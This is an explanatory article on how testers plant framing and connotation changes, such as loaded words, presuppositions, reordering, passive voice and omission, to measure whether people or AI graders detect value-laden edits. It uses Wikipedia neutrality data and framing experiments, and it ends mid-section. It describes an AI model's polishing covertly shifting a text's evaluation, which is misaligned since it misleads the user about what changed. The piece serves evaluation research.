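# Planting changes of framing and connotation to test whether value-laden edits are detected

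## Value-laden edits and the reason for planting them

A value-laden edit is a change of wording or order that alters the evaluation a text conveys while leaving its stated facts unchanged. Polishing is a natural place for one to slip in. Someone who asks an AI assistant to tidy a paragraph expects the words to change, and will probably check the names and numbers and little else. An invented line from a local newspaper, in three versions, shows how little it takes:

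- Original: "The council decided to end Monday opening at the library in order to save £40,000 a year."
- Harmless polish: "The council decided to end the library's Monday opening to save £40,000 a year."
- Value-laden polish: "The council decided to axe the library's Monday opening to save a mere £40,000 a year."

In all three versions, the same body took the same decision about the same day, for the same reason and the same sum. A fact-checker with the council's minutes would pass all three, but a reader of the third comes away thinking that the cut was rough and the saving hardly worth having.

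A word's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotation is the attitude it conveys about what it refers to. "End" and "axe" denote the same decision here, but only "axe" carries disapproval. Similarly, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* that a reporter can call the leftmost wing of the US Democratic Party "progressives" or "radicals" without changing which people the word refers to. They trace the distinction to the logician Gottlob Frege, who argued in 1892 that meaning has two components, the thing referred to and the way an expression presents it. On their account, "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" and "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens" are true in exactly the same circumstances, although the first is trivial and the second would start an argument. The match is not quite exact, since a child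 without papers is not a worker, and near-synonyms often differ slightly in what they refer to. People have long made such substitutions on purpose. Most of the hand-checked pairs in the evaluation by Webson and colleagues come from *The New American Lexicon*, a 2006 report that used focus groups to find wordings favourable to the Republican party line.

A single verb can convey several attitudes at once. In *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) give the example "x violated y". A writer who chooses that verb casts x as the antagonist and y as the victim, implies that y was harmed, is distressed and dislikes x, and assumes that y had value. A pilot showed that people struggled to label these attitudes for a bare verb, so the study gave crowd workers each verb in five short generic sentences, which supplied only a little of the context that connotation depends on.

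Framing is the wider term and means presenting the same matter in a way that favours one reading or judgement of it, with or without loaded words. "To save £40,000 a year, the council decided to end the library's Monday opening" may make the council look prudent because it puts the saving first. A text can also frame people through the roles it gives them, even if every sentence is accurate. In a corpus of news articles, Rashkin and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets often portrayed Barack Obama as attacking or criticising others, while left-leaning outlets portrayed him as the target.

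### Where the subject stops

Changing £40,000 to £60,000, or the council to the mayor, is a factual edit, which anyone with the record can catch. A stance change reverses a position that the author openly took, as it would if an editorial argued that the council should keep Monday opening and the polished version argued that it should not. In the library example, the writer takes no position, and the edit changes only the evaluation, leaving the facts the same.

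Swapping words with opposite connotations is sometimes a factual edit. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's accounts of wars, contrasts "defeated", which implies that its subject is powerful, with "survived", which suggests vulnerability. Replacing one verb with the other in an account of a battle would also change the reported outcome.

Research on revision has tended to group value-laden edits with harmless ones. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) built IteraTeR, a corpus of revisions to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts in which each edit is labelled by purpose. They first divide edits into those that change a text's meaning or information, such as changing an accuracy figure from 78% to 83%, and those that preserve it. The second group includes grammar, clarity and "style", a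 category that covers emotion, tone and voice, with "awfully rotten" as the example. Under this scheme, replacing "end" with "axe" would count as preserving meaning. The scheme is still in use, for instance in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026).

Du and colleagues' automatic classifier also performed worst on style edits. It found 7% of them, which the team attributed largely to scarcity, since only 128 of the 4,018 hand-labelled edits were style edits. Human annotators also had trouble separating style from clarity. Of the 1,601 edits with the final label "clarity", 1,023 drew at least one dissenting vote, and in about 30% of those disagreements the rival label was "style". The style category covers much more than evaluative wording, so none of these figures measures value-laden edits directly, but they give a reason to be wary when someone describes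 an edit as "just for clarity".

Two kinds of edit lie near the boundary between value-laden and factual edits. The first adds a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. One added adverb can presuppose either a judgement or a factual claim, so edits of both types can look alike. "The council finally ended Monday opening" presupposes that the change was overdue, which is a judgement, so the edit is value-laden. "The council again ended Monday opening" presupposes an earlier closure, which is a factual claim that may be false.

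The second is omission. If an editor deletes "to save £40,000 a year", everything left is true, but the council now seems to have acted on a whim. Deleted hedges are even harder to classify. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI models acting as graders detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Its test edits include dropping a "may" and dropping the conditions under which researchers observed an effect. Strictly, these are factual edits, because the new claim is stronger than the old one, but to an editor they look like tightening. Whoever builds a test has to decide beforehand whether to count such cases as factual or value-laden, since two people who decide differently can report different results for the same detector.

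### Why a text comparison does not settle it

Word processors can already show every difference between two drafts, but not which differences carry a value judgement. The classical method finds the longest sequence of words that both versions share in the same order and reports everything else as inserted, deleted or replaced. Run on the original library sentence and its value-laden version, it returns three differences: "axe the library's" has replaced "end", the words "at the library in order" have gone, and "a mere" has been added. The list is complete, but it doesn't separate the judgements, "axe" and "a mere", from the neutral changes. The first item even groups the loaded verb with a harmless phrase that only moved.

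Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, survey this research and object that these algorithms compare only surface text, often merge distinct edits, and lose track of text that has moved. Newer methods match stretches of text by meaning, which separates edits more cleanly, but someone still has to classify them. The survey recommends labelling edits by intention, so that the labels record why an editor made each change as well as what changed. This helps with much else, but whether an edit is value-laden depends on its effect. A sub-editor may write "axe" only because it is short enough for a headline. The label "made it shorter" would be accurate, even though the edit also made the sentence more hostile to the council.

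Chen and colleagues observe that changing two words can alter the correct verdict on a text, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged, so no threshold on the amount of change will separate edits that alter the verdict from edits that don't. They add that whether an edit is harmless depends on the question being asked about the text. Making a casual sentence formal, for example, changes its tone but not how well its claim fits the evidence.

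The job requires a detector, meaning any person, program or model asked whether an edit changed the evaluation. A detector may work from paired input (the original and the edited text) or single-text input (the edited text alone). The person who asked for the polish has both versions, while a reader of the published article has only the edited one. With a single text, the detector must compare the wording with an imagined neutral version, so at best it can detect slant. It cannot tell whether the assistant or the reporter chose "axe".

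Paired input removes that difficulty but allows other shortcuts, such as noticing which text is longer. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that used only surface features, like length and punctuation, on collections of labelled chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a set of human votes, the predictors' chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.30 from single answers and 0.35 from pairs. On RM-Bench, whose builders deliberately varied the style of the answers, it was 0.22 from single answers and 0.10 from pairs. Those pairs are two answers to one question, not a text before and after editing, but for edits too, a score on one kind of input is poor evidence about the other.

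### Why testers plant edits, and where the idea comes from

Suppose an assistant rewrites a thousand news paragraphs and a detector flags thirty of them. Reading those thirty is enough to count the false alarms. But nobody knows how many value-laden edits there were in total, so counting the ones the detector missed would require people to compare the other 970 paragraphs with their originals, and readers overlook edits and disagree about them.

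A planted edit is a value-laden edit that a tester inserts on purpose, so the tester knows its place, kind and direction from the start. If the tester plants a hundred and the detector flags sixty of them, it missed forty. The tester also mixes in control edits of similar size that leave the text's value judgments unchanged, which the detector should not flag. Without these controls the count means little, because a detector that flags everything will catch every planted edit.

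The practice is older than language models. Operators of SAGE, the American air-defence radar system, spent long shifts watching for very rare events, and the system fed artificial aircraft onto their screens to keep them alert and to measure their performance. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, proposed doing the same to programmers by adding errors to their code in secret. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remained. The arithmetic is short. If a tester plants S faults, and a search turns up s of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

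n × S / s.

If 50 faults are planted and testing finds 40 of them plus 12 real ones, the estimated total of real faults is 12 × 50/40 = 15, which leaves three still hidden. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Weinberg conceded that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as the radar system could imitate a real aircraft, and the same doubt applies to planted edits.

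Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out in 1978, uses planted changes to evaluate a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small mechanical change (an "and" turned into an "or", say), and runs the existing tests on every copy. The share of altered copies that the tests catch is their grade. A detector of value-laden edits can be graded the same way. Some changes to a program make no difference to what it does, so no test could catch them, and counting them as misses is unfair. Similarly, a planted edit that no reader takes as a judgement shouldn't count as a miss, and human readers are needed to identify such edits.

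Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this style of testing to language systems with a method called CheckList, which looks only at how a system's output responds to changes in the input. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move it in a known direction. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment score, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the model's score rose by more than the permitted margin in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs labelled tweets, because each only compares the outputs before and after the change. A control edit is in effect an invariance test of a detector, and a planted edit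 is a directional expectation test.

Researchers now apply the same pair of tests to AI models that grade text. Chen and colleagues complain that earlier work on such graders tested invariance thoroughly but, as far as they could find, never measured both properties together on text. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that runs both tests. Each alteration is labelled with its expected effect on the grade, and most alterations written by a language model are checked separately before they count. The faults in their trials are drops in quality, such as an unmet requirement, rather than shifts of judgement. Still, one result matters for any planted test, because it shows that a detection rate depends on the particular set of planted edits as well as on the detector. Changing which model wrote the alterations moved the rate at which graders caught damaging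 changes by 7.5 percentage points on average, but moved the rate at which they wrongly reacted to harmless ones by only half a point. The largest gap was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash grading answers to school maths problems, where it caught 48.6% of the damaging changes written by Qwen 3.8 Max and 67.6% of those written by Kimi K3.

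## Changing a judgement through word choice: the Wikipedia neutrality data

Wikipedia's editors have been removing value-laden wording from its articles for more than twenty years, and the site keeps every earlier version. Its neutral point of view (NPOV) policy calls for nonjudgemental language and forbids stating opinions as facts. Editors who enforce the policy often write "NPOV" in the edit comment, so researchers can search for those comments and recover each sentence from before and after the change. To plant a value-laden edit, a researcher can start with the repaired sentence and put the removed wording back.

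### The kinds of wording that editors remove

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) collected such edits from 7,464 articles whose neutrality had been disputed by editors. It sorted a sample of 100 edits into framing bias and epistemological bias. Framing bias consists of subjective or one-sided words that reveal the writer's stance. Epistemological bias is wording that subtly makes a claim more or less believable.

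| Class | Subtype | Edits out of 100 | Editor removed | Editor put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Subjective intensifier | 19 | "fantastic reproductions" | "accurate reproductions" |
| Framing | One-sided term | 38 | "liberated" (eastern Jerusalem) | "captured" |
| Epistemological | Factive verb | 3 | "research revealed that" | "research indicated that" |
| Epistemological | Entailment | 25 | "murdered three policemen" | "killed three policemen" |
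| Epistemological | Assertive verb | 11 | "Kuypers claimed" | "Kuypers stated" |
| Epistemological | Hedge | 4 | "a possibly higher standard" | "a higher standard" |

An intensifier adds the writer's feeling to a phrase but nothing a reader could check. A writer who uses a one-sided term takes a side in a dispute, because each side has its own name for the same thing. "Captured" and "liberated" can both describe troops taking the same ground, but "liberated" also implies that the troops were in the right.

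A factive verb presupposes that the clause after it is true. Writing that research "revealed" that a meditation technique produces a unique mental state presupposes that it does, whereas "indicated" leaves open that later work might overturn the finding. Presuppositions are hard to argue with because they remain when the sentence is negated. For example, "He didn't realise that the shop was shut" still presupposes that the shop was shut. An entailment is a further claim that follows from the meaning of the word itself. Calling a killing a "murder" adds that it was unlawful and premeditated, and "coerced into accepting a plea bargain" adds unwillingness to "accepted".

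Assertive verbs report what someone said, but they differ in how much trust they convey. "Say" and "state" are usually neutral, while "claim" suggests that the speaker may be wrong. Hedges such as "may" and "possibly" reduce the writer's commitment to a statement.

The same verb can introduce epistemological bias in one sentence and remove it from another. One editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" in a sentence about a disputed conspiracy theory. Another replaced "states" with "points out" in a sentence about a writer who called slavery horrible and cruel. According to Recasens and colleagues, a factive verb such as "point out" is unbiased when reliable sources all accept the claim and biased when only one camp does. Whether a noun is loaded also depends on context. Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, contrast a definition of abortion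 as "murder" with the sentence "In 2008 he was convicted of murder", where the word is the legal term.

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) added a third class, demographic bias, for wording that presupposes something about a gender, a race or another group. One example is "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity", where "his" presupposes that lead programmers are men. The editor changed it to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity."

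### Building the Wiki Neutrality Corpus

That example comes from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC), which Pryzant and colleagues compiled from Wikipedia's history between 2004 and 2019. They began with 423,823 revisions whose comments gave a neutrality-related reason. To keep only changes that were probably about bias, they threw out revisions that

- changed more than one sentence
- changed more than half of the words
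- consisted mostly of proper nouns
- fixed spelling or grammar
- added references or links
- altered tables, punctuation and the like
- made a tiny change, one that fewer than four single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions would reproduce.

A program then matched each earlier sentence with its later version using the word sequences they shared, and the team discarded pairs whose lengths were very different.

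These filters make the data cleaner but exclude some slanted edits. The WNC would have left out an edit that only changed "end" to "axe", as in the library example, because that takes just three character substitutions. The one-sentence rule also excludes any slant that depends on more than one sentence, such as moving a criticism to the top of a paragraph.

After filtering, 181,496 sentence pairs remained, averaging about four changed words each. In 55,503 of them, the editor changed or deleted exactly one word. The corpus also contains 385,639 sentences that the editor left unchanged next to a revised one. Pryzant and colleagues used these as examples of encyclopedic prose when training their rewriting program. The label "neutral" overstates the evidence that these sentences are neutral, since an editor who fixes one sentence may not have looked closely at its neighbour.

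The pairs are not labelled by type of bias, so the team labelled a random 500 by hand. Framing bias accounted for 57.7%, epistemological bias for 25.0% and demographic bias for 11.7%. The remaining 5.6% were noise, meaning the later sentence was not a more neutral version of the earlier one. In one noisy pair from the test set, the editor only replaced the name of a battle.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *WIKIBIAS*, applied much the same method to a copy of Wikipedia from January 2021, and annotators checked 4,099 pairs phrase by phrase. Of the phrases they judged biased, 74% were framing, 22% epistemological and 4% demographic. A test that draws on either collection without rebalancing it will therefore mostly measure whether a detector catches loaded words, and much less whether it catches presuppositions.

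### Running a pair backwards

Take a pair from the WNC about a video game whose play resembles that of *Dance Dance Revolution* (DDR).

1. Use the editor's later sentence as the original text: "Most of the gameplay is based on DDR."
2. Compare it with the earlier sentence to find what the editor removed. Here it was "pilfered from".
3. Put the removed wording back and leave everything else alone: "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR."
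4. Record the place of the edit, its kind, and whom it favours or harms. The comparison gives only the place. The tester has to supply the rest.
5. Check that no stated fact has changed.

This edit passes the check. Both sentences state that most of the gameplay comes from DDR. "Pilfered" calls the borrowing a theft, but few readers would take it as the report of a crime. (If the makers had paid for a licence, the case would be harder, because "pilfered" would then be false as well as unkind.)

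Restoring the original "murdered" in "After he killed three policemen, the colony proclaimed Kelly a wanted outlaw" changes the facts as well as adding a strong judgement. It implies that the killings were unlawful and premeditated, and a court could reject either claim. Entailments like this made up a quarter of the sample that Recasens and colleagues sorted, so a tester who reversed every pair without reading it could plant many edits that a fact-checker would catch without noticing the change in tone.

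The hard case is replacing "described" with "exposed". The example comes from Pryzant and colleagues' program, not an editor. The program took the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" and replaced "exposed" with "described". Reversing this edit turns a report that somebody called McCain unprincipled into a headline that presupposes he was. Whether the reversed edit adds a fact depends on the accusation. Here, "unprincipled" is a judgement that no record could confirm, so the edit presents somebody else's opinion as the writer's own and counts as value-laden.

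A pair in the WNC uses the same device with the opposite result. An editor changed "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "alleging a vast world conspiracy". Putting "revealing" back presupposes that the conspiracy exists, which is a factual claim. The tester therefore has to read what follows the verb as well as the verb itself. Someone could still object to "exposed", because it suggests that somebody produced evidence, and perhaps nobody did. It seems safest to group such edits separately, so that anyone who rejects them can exclude them from the score.

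Restoring only the loaded words matters most when the editor changed several things at once. In the programmer sentence, the editor removed "his" and also changed "usually" to "often". Restoring the whole sentence would therefore also raise the stated frequency, which is a change of fact. Such mixed edits are common, and only 3,593 of the 5,148 changed phrases that Zhong and colleagues examined carried any bias. The same problem can occur when the editor changes a single word. One editor replaced "fantastic" with "accurate", so reversing the edit would delete the claim that the reproductions are accurate. Writing "fantastic, accurate reproductions" would keep that claim and still plant the judgement.

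Reversing a pair also tends to make the sentence longer, because editors usually neutralise a sentence by cutting words. In 200 WNC pairs analysed in *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024), editors removed an average of 2.40 words and added 1.39, not counting function words such as "the". A detector could therefore catch many of the planted edits by length alone, unless the control edits add words about as often.

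### One editor's idea of neutral

In the WNC, a sentence is labelled "neutral" only because one editor left it that way. The edited sentence about the programmer still says "mired in obscurity", which is not a detached description of a career. Ashkinaze and colleagues found one editor who left the word "gimmick" in place and another who strengthened a claim by changing "can treat" to "treats" in a sentence about a herbal medicine clinic. Reversing that second pair would plant the more cautious sentence and label it as slanted. They also mention that editors of the article on clean coal technology made 142 rewrites of 39 facts in three years. A sentence pair from a history like that records one edit in a dispute, and the next editor may have undone it.

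Of the 500 pairs from the WNC, 5.6% involved no bias. In the 4,099 pairs that Zhong and colleagues' annotators checked, 699 of the earlier sentences, or 17%, contained no biased phrase that the editor had changed. The two samples come from different copies of Wikipedia and different annotators, so neither figure establishes the rate. But someone who reversed those 4,099 pairs without reading them would plant 699 edits that carry no judgement, and a perfect detector would appear to miss one planted edit in six.

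Hube and Fetahu showed crowd workers about 5,000 statements that Wikipedia editors had changed or deleted for point-of-view reasons, and the workers called only 37% of them biased. That figure doesn't apply to the WNC, whose filters are much stricter.

 Their sample took in outright deletions and complaints about relevance as well as wording, and the workers saw each statement without its repaired version.

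A sentence can also have several neutral versions. Pryzant and colleagues looked at 50 outputs from their rewriting programs that counted as errors because they differed from the editor's sentence. In 42% of them, the program had made a different change from the editor's, and four-fifths of those changes still neutralised the sentence. This does little harm to a planted test, which needs only one acceptable starting sentence. Swapping one neutral wording for another also makes a natural control edit.

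The genre is a more serious restriction. Wikipedia's editors try not to take sides, so open statements of opinion are rare and the slant that remains is mostly covert. Neutrality edits are most common in history, politics, philosophy, sports and language, and least common in subjects such as meteorology and science. Experienced editors make most of them. Newcomers with less than a month on the site made 15% of the neutralising edits but 34% of edits in general, and untrained readers often fail to find the word that an editor removed. The corpus therefore reflects the standards of experienced editors writing one kind of text. A cover letter or a charity appeal is supposed to be partial, and an assistant that polishes one can do harm by making it either more or less neutral.

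The WNC ends in 2019, so it misses any word that has become loaded since. Its age may also give language models an advantage, because they train on Wikipedia and the pairs are public under a permissive licence. A model that has memorised the repaired article might pick out the restored word from memory. Ashkinaze and colleagues raise this possibility, although the three models they tested still did poorly. For newer models, a high score on reversed pairs would be more convincing if they scored similarly on text written after their training ended.

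### Connotation lexicons as a second source

Fresh text has no record of removed words, so the tester needs another source of substitutions, such as a connotation lexicon, which lists words with their connotations. In *Connotation Lexicon*, Feng, Kang and colleagues (2013) set out to cover not only openly emotional words but also words that look objective, such as "nature" and "cheesecake".

Rashkin and colleagues averaged fifteen judgements per verb into scores between −1 and 1. Each verb has separate scores for the writer's attitude to the one who acts and to the one acted upon. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) gives the entry for "attack" as an example.

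The dehumanization study reports that the entry scores the writer's attitude as −0.6 towards the attacker and 0.23 towards the target. Replacing a verb that scores near zero on both with "attacked" should therefore make readers view the subject of the sentence more negatively and the object a little more sympathetically. The WNC does not predict which way an edit will shift readers' attitudes.

Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, used rules to combine older word lists into a lexicon of nouns and adjectives. They labelled 7,578 words on all six of their aspects: social value, politeness, impact on society, tangibility, sentiment and associated emotions. They found that 74.3% of 2,216 synonym pairs differed on at least one aspect. In the lexicon, "persistent" has positive social value and "relentless" has negative, so a tester could change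 "a persistent campaigner" to "a relentless campaigner" and expect the campaigner to seem worse.

The 74.3% overstates the supply of usable swaps. In Allaway and McKeown's example, "post" and "position" differ only in how tangible they are, which is not a judgement. Their synonym pairs also include "supporting" and "suffering", and exchanging those would make nonsense of most sentences. This is partly because the lexicon merges all the senses of a word into one label. When nine language researchers labelled 350 of the words, the lexicon matched their majority label 64.2% of the time. It seldom gave the opposite label, and most of the mismatches were over whether a word was neutral.

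More context helps somewhat. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) describes annotations of English, Spanish and Russian verbs shown in full phrases from newspapers, such as "the firefighter rescued the boy", where earlier work used placeholders like "X rescues Y". But the annotators saw each verb in its most common use, and a planted edit may put it in an uncommon one, so a person still has to read every substitution in its sentence, as with a reversed pair.

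General word lists also omit words that are loaded only within a particular dispute. Recasens and colleagues listed 654 words that editors had removed for neutrality from at least two articles. Two-thirds of them appeared in neither of two standard lists of subjective and sentiment words, and many were terms like "same-sex" and "execute", whose slant depends on the subject. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", an editor replaced "orthodox" with "mainstream trinitarian". "Orthodox" is an ordinary description in most contexts, but in an article about who counts as a true believer, it implies that the majority's theology is the correct one.

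## Changing a judgement through order and emphasis

Reversing a Wikipedia edit or swapping in "relentless" leaves a word that a reader can point to. But an editor can also slant a text without adding, removing or replacing a single word. Here are four invented sentences about the library in two different orders:

- Order A: "Monday is the library's quietest day. Thirty children attend the library's Monday homework club. Monday opening costs the council £40,000 a year. The council will end Monday opening in October."
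- Order B: "Thirty children attend the library's Monday homework club. The council will end Monday opening in October. Monday opening costs the council £40,000 a year. Monday is the library's quietest day."

In order A, the cost comes just before the decision and looks like the reason for it, while the children seem like a minor detail. In order B, the decision seems to hurt the children, and the cost and the quiet Mondays sound like excuses. Neither version gives a reason for the decision, so readers infer one from which sentences are next to each other.

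Grammar can do the same within a sentence. "The homework club will lose its room, but the council will save £40,000" emphasises the saving, and swapping the two halves emphasises the club's loss, because "but" usually gives more weight to what follows it. "Although" plays down its own clause, usually wherever that clause appears, so "The council will save £40,000, although the homework club will lose its room" still emphasises the saving, even though the club comes last. A tester who looked only at the order of the facts would wrongly record that edit as emphasising the club's loss.

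Changing the grammatical voice allows finer shifts in emphasis. "The council ended Monday opening" and "Monday opening was ended by the council" report the same facts, but the passive version moves the council to the end. "Monday opening was ended" leaves the council out, and "Monday opening ended" doesn't even imply that anybody made a decision.

### Selection and salience

In the standard account of framing, the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993, *Framing*) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral evaluation or remedy. An audience is more likely to notice salient information, find it meaningful or remember it. A writer can make a fact more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol. The two library paragraphs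 differ only in placement.

Salience also depends on the reader. Entman points out that even an obscurely placed remark can stand out to someone if it fits their beliefs, and that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone. A parent whose child goes to the homework club will probably notice the children in order A too.

Researchers distinguish equivalence frames from emphasis frames (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). Equivalence frames present the same information in logically equivalent ways, for example "two-thirds of voters favour the policy" and "one-third oppose it". Emphasis frames draw attention to different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or the economic consequences of homelessness. The best-known equivalence experiment, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill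 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when told that 400 would die.

Reordering resembles both kinds of frame. "A and B" is logically equivalent to "B and A", so the two library paragraphs are equivalent, but they differ in emphasis. According to Brugman, roughly nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. Many of those experiments gave different groups different considerations to think about, so their results can't show what happens when the considerations stay the same and only their order changes.

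Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability should end up with the same beliefs whatever order the information arrives in. But the order may itself be information, since people tend to put first what they think matters most. The same argument is usually made about wording. A person who mentions the two-thirds in favour of a policy probably supports it, and a reader who picks up on this is not being irrational. However, if an assistant chose the order while polishing the text, readers will draw conclusions about the author from a choice the author never made.

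### Lexical and informational bias

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction in news between lexical bias, which comes from a writer's wording, and informational bias, which comes from what the writer includes. It defines informational bias as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of the people in the news. In one example, Fox News reported that Democratic candidates demanding the release of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, also sought to collect new supporters and their email addresses. The same detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

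To compare the two types, Fan and colleagues built BASIL, a collection of 300 articles in which the *New York Times*, Fox News and the *Huffington Post* each covered the same 100 events. Annotators who did not know which outlet had published each article marked 1,249 stretches of informational bias and 478 of lexical bias. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of an article, while informational bias appeared throughout, nearly half of it inside quotations. The team suggests that journalists consciously avoid loaded language but can still include slanted information. These proportions come from finished news stories, and an assistant asked only to polish a text has less reason to add quotations or background, so its edits may show a quite different mix of the two types.

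In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) apply the same distinction to headlines from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. One pair, about a shooting in Portland, shows lexical bias. The left-leaning headline called the shooter a "suspect" and the dead man a "protester", while the right-leaning one used "gunman" and "victim". In another pair, about Donald Trump's hold on military aid to Ukraine, the outlets chose different facts to go with the same event. One linked the hold to his phone call with the Ukrainian president a few days later, and the other linked it to concerns about corruption. Lee and colleagues found that a headline is a good indicator of its article's framing, so changing which fact is in the headline may have more effect than an edit further down.

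Neither category quite fits a pure reordering. Fan and colleagues count the choice between active and passive voice as lexical, because rewriting the sentence removes the slant without changing its meaning. But the annotators recorded bias by marking stretches of text, and the slant in order B isn't in any particular stretch, since none of its sentences is loaded and all of them belong in the story.

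### Experiments on syntax and order

*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of order alone. In its first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report that girls and boys had performed equally well in school maths. Half read three statements of the form "girls do just as well as boys", and the other half read the same statements with the groups swapped. In both versions the groups are equal, but the group named second is the standard for judging the first. The participants then had to choose which sex was naturally more skilled at maths.

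| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not name the equality statements as influential (29%) | 77% | 35% |
| Named them as influential (71%) | 51% | 29% |

Participants could not answer "neither", so the percentages probably overstate how many held a firm view, although weighting the answers by confidence produced the same pattern. People who scored higher on a separate test of understanding implied meaning were more likely to choose the group that came second. This supports the view that readers infer something from the wording rather than merely reacting to it.

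Holmes and colleagues report that participants in earlier research, when asked directly, rated such statements as fairly egalitarian, even though the statements had shifted their answers about ability. When people are used as detectors, asking them whether a text is slanted can therefore give a different result from measuring what they think of its subject, even for the same edit.

Greene and Resnik (2009), in *More than Words*, studied sentence structure. They contrast "a soldier veered his jeep into a crowded market and killed three civilians" with "a soldier's jeep veered into a crowded market, causing three civilian deaths". The words are almost the same, but a prosecutor would prefer the first sentence and a defence lawyer the second. For their experiment they wrote short crime reports, each with three possible headlines:

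- active: "Man suffocates 24-year old woman"
- noun as subject: "Suffocation kills 24-year-old woman"
- passive: "24-year-old woman is suffocated"

Thirty-one volunteers rated, from 1 to 7, how sympathetic each headline was to the perpetrator. The active form scored significantly lower than either of the others (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). A separate group of 18 rated what the active and noun-subject sentences implied about the event. The more strongly a sentence implied that its subject had chosen to take part, the less sympathetic it seemed (a correlation of −0.78, from only 24 sentences). The volunteers were judging the headline and not the perpetrator, so the study shows that people can perceive this kind of slant, but not that it changes their opinion of him.

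Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, did measure opinions of the culprit. They gave 2,402 people a news story about a police killing in one of four forms: active ("a police officer killed a man"), passive with the officer named as the cause, passive without the officer, or intransitive ("a man dies"). When the story didn't mention a weapon, the less explicit forms made readers hold the officer less responsible and want lighter penalties, and the effect tended to grow with each step away from the active version. When the story said the man was armed, the effects were smaller, though still significant for the two forms that left the officer out. The passive that mentioned him had a weaker effect, so much of the effect of the passive voice may come from leaving out who acted. In American television news, the same team found less explicit wording in 35.6% of stories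 about police killings and 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians, with a wider gap in opening sentences.

The evidence is shakier for accidents. Fausey and Boroditsky, in *How much for a transitive?*, compared descriptions that name someone as the cause with ones that don't, as in the difference between "I broke my toy" and "my toy broke". Naming the person led to more blame and higher estimates of what they should pay. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, tested further accidents and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on punishment in any. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, studied more than 22,000 posts on a forum where users judge whether the writer was in the wrong. First-person passives appeared at different rates in posts that received different verdicts,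 but this is only a correlation, and people who did something worse may also describe it differently.

Evidence about the order of whole sentences, which is what the library paragraphs vary, is thinner still. *Two-sided messages in GM food news* reports an online experiment in which people read about the risks of genetically modified food before the benefits, the benefits before the risks, or an unrelated article. Reading the risks first produced more anger than reading the unrelated article. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the two orders would be, because an article about risks might annoy people whatever its order. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes experiments using a mock theft case with twelve pieces of evidence. What people read first did not influence their verdict by shaping their story of the crime.

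The Bonn Institute, in advice for journalists, reports that material in the middle affects judgement and memory least, and that people remember the end even better than the beginning. If so, order A hides the children better than a version that ended with them would. Burns, Pothos and White (2025) also found, in *Dwelling on the Bad*, that people give negative arguments more weight, so a good fact at the top may not offset a bad one buried lower down. On present evidence, a tester can expect some changes of syntax to shift readers' judgements, but should test any reordering of sentences on readers before counting it as a planted edit.

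### Omission

Deleting the homework club from order A would help the council more than any rearrangement could. Entman argues that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, and news outlets do differ in what they leave out. Ziems and Yang (2021) analysed 82,000 articles about police killings in the United States and found that liberal outlets put more emphasis on systemic injustice, while conservative outlets were more likely to mention the victim's criminal record, which an article can omit without stating anything false.

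A strictly value-laden edit can't drop a fact, though, and the shortened library paragraph no longer mentions the children. Someone comparing the two versions could object to the deletion without considering connotation. But classifying all omissions as factual edits would also be awkward, because they include agentless passives, the classic example of slanted syntax.

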